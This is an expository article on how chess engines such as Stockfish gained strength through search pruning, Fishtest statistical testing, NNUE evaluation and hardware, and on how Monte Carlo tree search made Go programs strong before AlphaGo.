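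Late-move reductions exploit good move ordering. If the ordering is reliable, the twentieth move on the list is rarely the best, so the program searches it less deeply and repeats the search at full depth only if the move scores better than expected. Suppose a position has 36 moves, and the program searches four at full depth and the rest two turns shallower. If each extra turn multiplies the number of nodes by six, a reduced search visits 1/36 as many nodes as a full one. Searching all 36 moves then takes about as many nodes as searching five at full depth, plus any repeated searches.

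Stockfish uses some of the savings for extensions, which search forcing or critical moves deeper than the rest. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records the developers' estimates of the value of individual techniques. Razoring, which cuts a search short when a position looks hopeless, was worth 2 points, and singular extensions, which look further when one move is much better than the others, were worth 60. The Stockfish developers describe their program as the most aggressive in both pruning and extensions, and say that it therefore overlooks some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

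### What a smaller branching factor buys

The effective branching factor, *B*, summarises how quickly a search grows. If a search to a given depth takes *B*<sup>depth</sup> nodes, then at a fixed budget

depth = log(nodes) / log(*B*)

A billion nodes would buy the following depths if the factor stayed constant.

| Branching factor | Kind of search | Depth in turns |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Plain minimax | 5.8 |
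| 6 | Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering | 11.6 |
| 2.5 | About the level of Shredder 6, from 2002 | 22.6 |
| 1.5 | About the level of recent Stockfish versions in deep searches | 51.1 |

The figure for Shredder comes from Laskos's *Branching Factor of top engines*, which averaged over 30 middlegame positions. It used the more common definition of branching factor, which the Chessprogramming wiki gives as the number of nodes searched at one depth divided by the number at the depth before. The Stockfish project takes the root of the total node count, as in the formula above. For Stockfish 17 at depth 49, the root is 1.49. Between depths 30 and 49, the node count grew by a factor of only about 1.24 for each extra turn, but the root also includes the much faster growth near the start.

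*Useful data* lists how many nodes successive versions of Stockfish needed in a single search from the starting position. With 6 to 7 million nodes, Stockfish 9 reached depth 20 and Stockfish 17 reached depth 30. To reach depth 49, Stockfish 10 needed 121 billion nodes, 338 times as many as the 357 million Stockfish 17 needed, although the branching factor had fallen only from 1.68 to 1.49.

That ratio is not a speed-up factor, because two versions searching to the same nominal depth do not play equally well. A program can reach a higher depth by discarding more moves, some of which may be good. Stockfish 14 used 62 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, but only 3.4 times as many to reach depth 24, which is closer to the depth they reach per move in a one-minute game. But Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to make such games even. Depth therefore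 explains only part of the improvement, and the rest came from choosing better moves to search and evaluating positions better.

### How Fishtest decides

Since a pruning rule can discard good moves, developers cannot know in advance whether it helps. Stockfish's developers test it on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. As the Stockfish team describes it, each volunteer's computer downloads the current and modified programs, compiles them, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A server manages the queue and stops each test once the evidence is strong enough. Contributors must submit every idea separately, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. A change must pass first in games of 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds a move, then in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6.

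The stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about how much a change gains. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists them as 0 and 2 points in the short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 points in the long ones. As results come in, the server calculates how probable they would be under each hypothesis, divides the probability for the larger gain by the probability for the smaller, and takes the logarithm. The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. These limits correspond to odds of 19 to 1, so a change worth exactly the smaller gain passes 5% of the time, and one worth exactly the larger gain passes 95% of the time. A worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the short games and a lower chance of passing the long ones, so fewer than one in 400 should pass both.

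These bounds are in normalized Elo, a version of the scale that adjusts for draws and openings. The two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the test scores the two games as a pair with five possible results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* reports that this takes substantially fewer games than scoring each game separately as a win, draw or loss. A separate statistical check screens for volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from the others.

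Detecting a small gain still takes a great many games. Michel, in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, showed that the expected number of games in a test is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between its two bounds. For a gap of 6 points on a related scale, he calculated that a test takes about 28,000 games on average in the worst case, when the true gain is midway between the bounds. A gap of 2 points takes nine times as many, about 255,000, though playing games in pairs now reduces the number.

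The same design is inefficient for large differences. A forum user ran a test with the bounds Stockfish used at the time, playing the program Komodo at a depth of eight turns against itself at seven. The test stopped only after the deeper search had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, a lead of about 160 Elo points. Linscott replied in *sprt and margin of error* that he and his colleagues had tuned Fishtest's settings for small improvements.

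Fishtest also helps tune the numerical constants in the search. The program plays short matches in which one side uses a slightly higher value for a constant and the other a slightly lower one, and the tuning procedure then moves the constant towards whichever value scored better. It can adjust many constants at once, and the new values then go through the ordinary test. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records one such set, which passed two tests at a very long time control with 78,172 and 44,360 games. The results work out to gains of about 1.4 and 2.4 points.

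### Adding up small patches

In May 2025 the developers accepted a change that brought a gain of typical size. It altered how a penalty in the search depends on depth. The forum thread *Stockfish* reports a gain of 3.38 points over 31,648 games in the short games. In the long games, the change took 177,720 games to pass, with 45,524 wins, 44,920 losses and 87,276 draws. The new version won 604 more games than it lost, for a score of 50.17%, or a gain of 1.18 points.

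Forty changes of that size would add 47 points if their effects added up, about as much as a recent major release. The results in *Useful data* give a rough conversion from points to compute. When Stockfish 14 had four times as much thinking time in one-minute games against Stockfish 17, it narrowed the gap by 76 points, or 38 per doubling. At that rate, one change worth 1.18 points is equivalent to making the program about 2% faster, and all forty are equivalent to making it about 2.4 times as fast.

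The measured gains of real patches do not simply add up. Two pruning rules may save the same nodes, so the second adds less than its test suggested. A test that stops as soon as the results look good enough also tends to overestimate the gain of the patches that pass. Some accepted changes even weaken the engine slightly, because the developers apply looser bounds, −1.75 and 0.25 points, when a change simplifies the code. The developers therefore measure overall progress separately. According to a contributor to the Lichess thread *Quick question*, they play a fixed number of games against the last major release, whereas they test individual patches against the latest development version.

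### A small network built for a CPU

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written rules. Their replacement, NNUE (short for efficiently updatable neural network), came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, a programmer called Nodchip built it into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. The project officially adopted it in Stockfish 12.

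The original network encoded the position twice, once from each player's side. Each input stood for a combination of that player's king square and the type, colour and square of one other piece. With 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece other than kings, and 64 squares for each, each side had about 41,000 possible inputs, of which at most 30 were active in any position. For each side, the first layer added up the weights of the active inputs to produce 256 numbers. Three very small layers then turned the combined 512 numbers into an evaluation.

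The first layer held over 10 million weights and the later ones fewer than 20,000, so a full calculation would have spent most of its time on the first. But an ordinary move only switches off the input for the piece's old square and switches on the one for its new square, so the program can update the stored sums by subtracting the old input's weights and adding the new one's. A capture also switches off the captured piece's input. A king move changes every input on that player's side, so the program has to recalculate those sums in full, but most moves in a search are not king moves.

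*Useful data* reports that when the developers disabled this shortcut in a 2023 version, the speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes a second, and the program lost 68 points (±9.5) in one-minute games with unbalanced openings.

The network also suits a central processor (CPU), which can use it to evaluate a position in less than a millionth of a second. Alpha-beta search needs each result to determine which position to examine next, whereas a graphics processor (GPU) is efficient only when it evaluates many positions together. The Stockfish developers therefore use GPUs to train the network but not to play.

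NNUE, Stockfish's neural network for evaluating positions, roughly halved the number of nodes searched per second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network still beat the one without it by 93 Elo points in a match of 60,000 games, played at 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds a move. The gain per node was larger, since better evaluation also had to make up for the loss of speed. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the full gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points, which includes other changes made between the two versions.

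The network seems to have helped at first by improving judgement rather than by narrowing the search, since the last version with only the old evaluation needed 40.6 million nodes to reach depth 30 and Stockfish 12 needed 41.4 million. Endgame tables list the correct result for every position with few pieces. In the fast games recorded in *Useful data*, tables for up to six pieces added 15.8 points to Stockfish 11, 7.2 to Stockfish 12 and only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. Presumably the tables added less because the network had learned much of what the program previously had to look up.

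### Training data from a larger network

The first Stockfish networks were trained on millions of positions to predict the evaluation that a search of moderate depth had produced for each. A quick evaluation could then provide some of the information that had previously required a search. From version 14, the Stockfish team also used data from Leela Chess Zero, a free program that evaluates positions with a much larger network.

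Leela's data soon became central, and the Stockfish team called it essential when releasing version 17. In announcing version 18, the team mentioned over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. The team reports that a strong Leela network evaluated all of the hundreds of billions of positions used to train version 19. The developers also changed the inputs to Stockfish's network. Version 18 added information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed the redundant part of that information and added features for pairs of pawns.

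Leela spends far more computation than Stockfish on each position and examines far fewer positions. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, a 2020 Chess.com article, reports that Stockfish with NNUE examines more than 50 million positions a second, 500 times as many as Leela, which implies about 100,000 for Leela. Leela's search, unlike Stockfish's, can collect many positions and send them to the GPU in one batch.

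The two approaches produce programs of broadly similar strength. In a 600-game Chess.com tournament in 2020, Leela, Stockfish 11 and the new Stockfish performed about equally well. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists two cup finals in which Stockfish beat Leela, with six wins, three losses and 13 draws in June 2025, and seven wins, three losses and 12 draws in January 2026. These matches cannot show which program uses compute better, because Stockfish runs on a CPU and Leela on a GPU, and they do very different amounts of work per node.

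Stockfish's network has improved by training on positions evaluated by Leela's network, which takes more compute to run. Evaluating those positions adds to the compute needed to train Stockfish but not to run it, so the whole gain from Leela appears as software progress in a test on the same machine.

### Gains by release

*Useful data* compares Stockfish 7 to 15 in a tournament with 5 seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds a move, repeated with three sets of openings. The UHO set gives one side a clear advantage, and the other two are more balanced. The table shows each release's rating gain over the one before.

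| Release | UHO openings | noob openings | 8moves openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 96 | 97 | 87 |
| Stockfish 9 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| Stockfish 10 | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| Stockfish 11 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| Stockfish 12 | 174 | 217 | 174 |
| Stockfish 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| Stockfish 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| Stockfish 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |

Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, gained more than any other version in the table, but the rest of the program kept improving before and after it. Its gains over Stockfish 11 are well above the 130 points that Doggers gives, which shows how much the test conditions matter. Version 14 leads version 7 by 512 to 611 points in the table. The announcement of version 14 claimed a lead of at least 400 points, or about 80 a year.

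For the later releases, the project's announcements give the following gains:

- Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15.
- Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16.
- Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 points over version 17.
- Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, which includes the gain of 17.1.
- Stockfish 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18.

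The announcements of versions 17, 18 and 19 do not give the time control or the openings. In a forum post, *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Guier (2025) quotes tests of a development version from two months before the release of version 18. It led Stockfish 17 by 44.8 points on one processor core and 40.5 on eight, each plus or minus 1.3. In the eight-core games, each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. The project's headline figures therefore probably come from its regular progress tests at about that speed, and "up to" probably refers to the best of several results.

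Taken at face value, the four major steps from version 15 to version 19 add up to 186 points in less than four and a half years. That is a little over 40 points a year, about half the rate the team gave for the years before version 14. Progress may have slowed, but rating points have also become harder to gain as the programs draw more of their games.

### Draws and related opponents

Draws shrink a rating lead, as an example from the Stockfish developers shows. A program that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 has clearly beaten its opponent, but its score of 58.5% gives it a lead of only 60 points. The same ratio of wins to losses without any draws would give it a lead of about 390. Balanced openings now lead to draws almost every time in slower games between top programs of similar strength. Testers therefore prefer openings that give one side a clear advantage, and have each program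 play both sides. The stronger program can then win when it has the advantage and draw when its opponent has it.

The choice of openings matters even more in one-minute games than in faster ones. Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points with the UHO set but by only 72 with the more balanced noob set. With the noob set, 62% of game pairs ended level, compared with 15% for UHO. *Useful data* also gives a measure that ignores level pairs and compares only the pairs each program won, counting a pair double if one program won both games. By this measure the lead is 221 with UHO and 205 with the noob set, so almost all of the difference between 164 and 72 comes from level pairs.

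Longer games do not always reduce the rating difference between versions. In tests of 40,000 games each, making the games six times as long raised the gain from Stockfish 7 to 8 from 96 points to 100, and the gain from 8 to 9 from 58 to 69. The gain from 9 to 10 fell from 71 to 66. Draws from balanced openings limited the rating differences between these versions less than they do between stronger ones.

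Gains are usually smaller when Stockfish faces other programs. SCCT, an independent rating list, puts Stockfish 12 at 3662, version 13 at 3692, version 14 at 3715, version 15 at 3750 and version 16 at 3775. The rating rose 88 points from version 12 to version 15, compared with 174 to 222 in the project's own tournament. Version 16 gained 25 points, half the project's maximum of 50.

Draws explain part of this. On the SCCT list, the share of games drawn rose from 54% for Stockfish 12 to 78% for Stockfish 16. But the project's tournament with the balanced 8moves set gave 174 points, twice as many as SCCT, so the choice of openings cannot explain everything. Longer games may have reduced the gain further, and the choice of opponent probably matters too. Two versions of Stockfish share most of their code and evaluate positions in much the same way, so the newer one often finds what the older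 one finds and a little more. An unrelated program makes different mistakes, and a change that exploits a weakness of the previous Stockfish may be useless against it. Fishtest selects for such changes because every patch has to beat Stockfish itself.

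## How much of the rise in chess ratings came from hardware

Tests on a single machine cover only programs that people can still run, and most of those are recent. For earlier decades, the main evidence is rating lists and match records, which show how strong programs were on the computers of their day. Published estimates of hardware's share of the rise in ratings range from about half to nearly all.

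### How the lists work

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. But the standard has changed over the years, and a single list can mix several kinds of machine. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) covers two hardware levels. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), Leela Chess Zero ranks first running on a graphics card, 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13 on an ordinary processor. Each entry rates a program together with its machine, so an improvement in either can raise the top rating.

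The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) remove most of the effect of hardware. According to Grace, hardware and thinking time for the main list must be equivalent to 40 moves in 40 minutes on a particular 2.4 GHz Athlon processor, so a tester with a faster computer allows less time. In the forum thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, one contributor claimed that all the lists work this way, so every rating difference comes from software. This is roughly true of CCRL, but not of SSDF when it changes machines.

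Comparing ratings across decades is difficult even on fixed hardware. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A direct match between a program from 1990 and one from 2020 would provide little information, because a program rated 1,000 Elo lower can expect to score about three points in a thousand games. Rating lists connect the two programs through a chain of intermediate opponents, and the errors in each link can accumulate.

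The people who run the lists also change how they calculate ratings. On a third list, CEGT, all the top programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the programs had not become weaker. A member of the CCRL project told Grace that experiments with the rating method had probably caused similar jumps on CCRL. Between 2006 and 2021, the top rating rose by 585 points on CCRL but by 778 on CEGT, which calculates ratings with different software.

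### What is a doubling worth?

Grace estimated that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that about half of this came from hardware. The 50-point figure is fairly well supported, since the top programs on SSDF's year-end rating lists improved at about that rate from 1985 to 2007, and in 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. Hardware's share is much less certain, and Grace calls the estimates of its effect very noisy and says only that they are consistent with half.

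Her reasoning follows the residual method, so the result depends on how many rating points each doubling of speed adds. The forum rule of thumb is 60. David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, gave an estimate of 50 to 70, which is cited in the same thread on software and hardware. A 2003 discussion began from the claim that SSDF's own ratings implied only 35. Replying in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, Nerici (2003) suggested that some estimates were higher because they came from self-play, where extra speed probably brings unusually large gains.

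The table applies these values to a rise of 50 points a year, with computer speed doubling either every two years or every 18 months.

| Points per doubling | Where the value comes from | Hardware's share, two years | Hardware's share, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | SSDF ratings, as read in 2003 | 35% | 47% |
| 50 | Lower end of Levy's estimate | 50% | 67% |
| 60 | Forum rule of thumb | 60% | 80% |
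| 77 | Belle's self-play, with six times the compute per extra turn | 77% | 103% |

In the bottom right corner of the table, hardware accounts for more than the entire rise, which would mean that software changes made chess programs slightly weaker. Half is a reasonable estimate of hardware's share, but the table would support a third or three quarters almost as well.

### The new machine and Deep Rybka 3

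In 2008 SSDF replaced its 1,200 MHz Athlon computers, with 256 megabytes of memory, with 2.4 GHz Q6600 machines that had two gigabytes. The change doubled the clock speed, quadrupled the number of processor cores and moved the programs from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. According to Grace, the average program's rating rose by 120 points. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. All the progress in SSDF's top rating between 2007 and 2012 came in this 2008 jump, and the list alone cannot show how much was due to the new program.

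CCRL and CEGT did not change their hardware at that point, so their ratings help separate the effect of the new program from that of the new machines. In 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 arrived, the top rating rose by 87 points on CCRL and 107 on CEGT, which confirms that the program was a large improvement. Grace found that SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, about what the average program had gained from SSDF's new machines. If Deep Rybka 3 contributed about as much on SSDF as on the other two lists, hardware accounted for a little over half of SSDF's jump. That share is not typical of a single year, because SSDF's old computers were already several years out of date.

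The 120 points also provide a rough check on how many points a doubling adds. Grace used CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions to estimate that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that moving to 64 bits adds about 30. Quadrupling the cores counts as two doublings, so the extra cores and the move to 64 bits should together have added 90 to 150 points. That leaves at most 30 of the 120 points for the doubled clock speed, and possibly none.

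Grace considered her results close to the forum rules of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. However, those rules would give 60 points for speed, 80 for the cores and 30 for the move to 64 bits, a total of 170. Her results may have fallen short because extra speed helped less in programs that were already strong, or because some programs on the list could not use four cores or 64-bit instructions, which would have lowered the average.

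Grace also concluded that almost all progress since 2006 came in the 2008 jump, with none afterwards. Later ratings do not support this. On the lists' 2021 scales, the top rating rose 118 points on CCRL and 169 on CEGT between 2008 and 2013. Changes in the rating methods probably hid these gains from her.

### Was it all hardware in the 1980s?

The highest estimate of hardware's share comes from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monroe Newborn. They estimated that a chess program must run about six times as fast to search one level deeper. They found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 rating points for each extra level that faster hardware allowed, and argued that this supported the value of a level found in Ken Thompson's tests of Belle.

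This would leave almost nothing for software improvements such as better evaluation or pruning. At 50 points a year, the best programs would have gained 550 points over those 11 years. If each level was worth 200 points, that gain equals 2.75 levels, which would take a 140-fold increase in speed.

Grace finds that implausible, partly because Belle gained 200 points per level only between ratings of about 1400 and 2000, and gained less above 2000. The best programs had reached about 2000 by 1980, so for most of the period hardware should have added fewer than 200 points per level. If ratings still rose by 200 points per level, something else must have contributed, most likely better software.

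Her other argument is that later software gains on fixed hardware were large. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2892 on CCRL, while Rybka 4.1 was rated 3102 on equivalent hardware, a difference of 210 points. A version of Komodo, the best program on the list with the same number of processors, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1. These gains came roughly two decades after the period that Levy and Newborn studied, so they make it seem unlikely that software made no progress in the 1980s, but they can't rule it out.

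### A regression from 1957 to 2019

Thompson and colleagues estimated the value of each doubling from the historical record rather than assuming it. Their data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. For the years up to 2006 they used matches between computers and humans, and for later years the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They measured computing power in positions searched per second. Over the whole period, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power grew by 38% a year, doubling in slightly more than two years.

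Their main regression covers 31 programs and gives the line

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log<sub>10</sub>(computing power)

The 88% of variation that computing power explains is the regression's *R*². The remaining 12% is the sum of the ratings' squared distances from the line, divided by the sum of their squared distances from the average rating. It measures how widely programs scatter around the line, not a share of the points gained since 1957. The scatter includes differences in software between programs with similar computing power, as well as errors in the ratings and in the estimates of speed.

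The 12% is a poor measure of software's contribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every seven years and each tenfold increase adds 100 points, while better software adds a steady 20 points a year. Over seven years, a program gains 100 points from hardware and 140 from software. A regression on computing power alone would fit perfectly, attributing 240 points to each tenfold increase and leaving 0% for software, even though software provided 58% of the gain.

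Thompson and colleagues' data are close to this extreme. The date explains 88% of the variation in computing power, coincidentally the same figure as in the main regression. If they had included both date and computing power in one regression, only the remaining 12% of the variation in computing power could have helped separate the two effects. The standard error for computing power would have been almost three times as large as if the two variables were uncorrelated.

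Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by pointing to engineers' experiments, which show that extra computing power improves performance. Those experiments don't prove that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points. In their conclusion, they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is easier to defend than a claim about hardware alone.

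Positions per second depend partly on software too. Making the evaluation faster raises the count on the same computer, while adding a slower but more accurate evaluation lowers it. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the line gives a rating of about 3,090. At the 78 million that Stockfish reached on Hippke's choice of a good desktop processor for 2021, it gives about 2,990. Stockfish 13's actual rating that year was 3,547, about 560 points higher. The ratings come from different pools, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

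In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues try to remove the shared trend with first differences, which compare the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in computing power. If both had just risen steadily over time, this regression would show no relationship. For chess, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power falls from 242 points to 93 (standard error 55), and computing power explains only 3% of the variation.

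Computing power grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year. If each tenfold increase added 242 rating points, hardware would account for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or 90%. If it added only 93, hardware would account for 13 points, or about a third. The 95% margin around that lower estimate runs from zero to three quarters of the yearly gain.

The lower estimate is 28 points per doubling, close to the low values from SSDF, but it is too imprecise for the agreement to mean much. Thompson and colleagues point out that the method counts only immediate effects, while programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. The chess results also look odd because they use 82 observations, although the main regression has only 31 programs, and because the typical error is 1,767 points, which is hard to believe for the difference between successive programs.

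### Hyatt and Adamczewski

Robert Hyatt wrote Cray Blitz, a champion program of the 1980s, and later Crafty. In 2010 he compared how much Crafty had gained from faster computers and from changes to the program. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports that about two thirds of the gain came from hardware and one third from software. Hyatt had earlier given hardware even more of the credit. A post by michiguel, in *Hardware vs Software*, reproduces another programmer's recollection that "Bob", evidently Hyatt, had said at a 2008 tournament that software played no serious role.

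That programmer objected that alpha-beta search had reduced the branching factor from 40 to 6. This is a huge reduction, but alpha-beta was standard long before Crafty existed, so it cannot count as progress over Crafty's lifetime. It would count in a comparison that started with the first chess programs.

People also disagreed about which of Crafty's gains to credit to hardware. Its speed rose from about 30,000 positions a second on an early Pentium to about 30 million on a six-core processor. This thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which at 60 rating points per doubling is worth 600 points. If those 600 points were two thirds of Crafty's total gain, changes to the program added the other 300. But six cores help only if the programmer has written a search that divides the work between them, and one critic accused Hyatt of counting this software engineering as hardware progress.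 Crafty's gains may also understate what software could do, because Rybka, Houdini and other programs led the rating lists in Crafty's later years.

Tom Adamczewski reached a similar ratio in *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022). According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), he examined how chess programs improved at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. The same paper later groups chess with SAT and linear programming as fields in which hardware generally accounts for "slightly more" of the improvement, which does not fit well with a ratio of two to one.

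Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is only part of hardware progress. Newer chips also do more work per cycle and have more cores and faster memory. If Adamczewski attributed all the improvement at a fixed clock speed to software, he counted these gains as software too, and hardware's true share would be above two thirds. These gains can be large, since by Grace's estimates the extra cores and the 64-bit system contributed most of the 120 points from SSDF's 2008 change.

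### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Method | What was held fixed | Credit to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Newborn | 1978–1989 | Rating gain per extra level of search | The value of a level, at about 200 points | Nearly all |
| Grace | Four decades to 2013 | Residual | The value of a doubling, from rough evidence | About half |
| SSDF compared with CCRL and CEGT | 2008 | Difference between jumps | The machines on CCRL and CEGT | A little over half of one jump |
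| Hyatt | About 15 years to 2010 | Old and new Crafty, old and new computers | The program family | About two thirds |
| Thompson and colleagues, main regression | 1957–2019 | Rating against computing power | Nothing | 88% of the variation in ratings |
| Thompson and colleagues, first differences | 1957–2019 | Change in rating against change in computing power | Steady trends over time | About a third of the points, very uncertain |
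| Adamczewski | Long run | Improvement at equal clock speed | Clock speed | About two thirds |

The 88% is a share of variation, so it can't be compared with the other figures, which are shares of the improvement. Those other estimates differ partly in what they count as hardware. Gains from extra cores count as software if hardware is measured by clock speed, and gains from faster code count as hardware if it is measured by positions per second. Even with perfect data, software's share would depend on whether the calculation changed the software or the hardware first.

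The period also matters, because extra speed adds fewer points to a strong program than to a weak one. The best programs were rated about 2000 in 1980, near the start of Levy and Newborn's period, whereas the programs on CCRL were already stronger than any human in 2006. Over the next 15 years, the top rating on CCRL rose 39 points a year with hardware held nearly constant, and the top rating on CEGT rose 52. Software alone therefore added about as many points a year as Grace found for hardware and software together over the previous four decades.

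If computer speed doubled every two years during that period and each doubling added 60 points, as the forum rule says, faster hardware would have added another 30 points a year. Software's share of the rise would then have been 57% on CCRL and 63% on CEGT. If each doubling added only 35 points, the shares would have been 69% and 75%. The test of Stockfish 3 and 13 in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* also suggests that software contributed more than hardware from 2013 to 2021.

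## Go programs and Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo

Alpha-beta search never produced a strong Go program. Go programs became strong only after 2006, when programmers adopted a search that judges a position by playing it out to the end many times.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, or 9 by 9 for short games. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan scale. For each amateur rank between two players, the weaker player gets one extra stone at the start, called a handicap stone.

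### Why alpha-beta failed

According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), a Go player has about 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to examine about 8 million positions to look six turns ahead in Go, compared with about 50,000 in chess.

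Evaluating positions was a greater obstacle for Go programs than the number of moves. Coulom (2006) points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Go on the 9×9 board has fewer possible positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves, yet chess techniques still could not produce a program stronger than experienced humans. Counting pieces gives a chess program a fair first estimate of who is ahead, but in Go a player with less territory often has a better strategic position, and a stone may decide a fight hundreds of moves later. Gelly and colleagues rated the best evaluation formulas at beginner level.

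### Random games and a growing tree

A finished game of Go is easy to score. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann used this fact in a program called Gobble, which played random moves from a position to the end of the game, scored the result, and repeated this many times. Each simulated continuation is called a playout. Coulom recalls in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that other programmers did not take Gobble seriously, and that little happened for ten years, until Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter tried playouts again. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), their program also found reasonable moves without an evaluation formula, but playouts from the current position alone did not give great results.

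One weakness of purely random playouts is that they treat all replies as equally likely. If a move wins against 199 replies and loses to one, nearly every playout makes it look excellent, although a competent opponent will find the refutation. Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by remembering which replies worked. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each node until the path leaves the stored tree.
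2. **Expand.** Add the new position to the tree.
3. **Simulate.** Play from there to the end of the game with random or partly random moves.
4. **Update.** Add the result to the win and visit counts of every node on the path.

The standard rule for selecting a move is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It gives each move the score

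score = *W*/*N* + *C* × √(ln *T* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of playouts that began with this move, *W* the number of those that the player to move won, and *T* the number of playouts through the position as a whole. The constant *C* sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose *C* is 0.5, move A has won 60 of 100 playouts and move B has won 10 of 20, so *T* is 120. A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. The search tries B next, although A has won more often, because B's win rate is less certain after only 20 playouts. If B loses the next two playouts, its score falls to 0.69 and the search returns to A.

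The same rule also chooses the opponent's replies, so a strong refutation soon receives most of the playouts and lowers the average of the move it refutes. With enough playouts, the averages converge to the minimax values, though Gelly and colleagues warn that this may take a very long time. The method helped most in games that had no good evaluation function. In chess, which had one, UCT alone was not competitive, according to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012).

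### Crazy Stone and MoGo

Rémi Coulom started writing Crazy Stone in July 2005. He devised a selection rule that divided playouts according to each move's estimated chance of being better than the current best. At the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin, the program won the 9×9 tournament with 17 points from 20 games but scored only 2 out of 10 on the full board, according to the Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone* page.

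Coulom also used an Athlon 3400+ PC to run 100-game matches on the small board between Crazy Stone and GNU Go, a free program of the older kind. Crazy Stone lost most of the games but did better with more time, winning 25% with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board this way was reasonable for 19×19.

MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and others, removed that doubt by winning the 19×19 Olympiad in 2007. That year it also became the first program to beat a professional on the 9×9 board, in a game with 10 minutes a side. Another program, Fuego, beat the top professional Zhou Junxun on the 9×9 board in 2009. On the full board, programs still needed large handicaps. MoGo beat one professional with a nine-stone handicap in 2008 and Zhou with seven stones in 2009, and the program Zen beat Aoba Kaori with six in 2010.

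### Shared statistics and better playouts

Plain UCT learns slowly because it collects separate statistics for every move in every position. In Go, a good point to play often stays good for several turns, whatever happens elsewhere on the board. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which MoGo introduced, therefore also counts playouts in which the same player made the move later. It mixes the two win rates:

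value = (1 − *β*) × direct win rate + *β* × shared win rate

The weight *β* starts near 1 and falls as direct evidence accumulates. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, one playout began with a move and lost, while nine playouts included that move at some point and seven of them won. Direct statistics alone would value the move at zero. With the weights given for the program Pachi in *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012), *β* is 0.90 and the move's value is 0.70. After 30,000 playouts that begin with the move, *β* is below 0.1.

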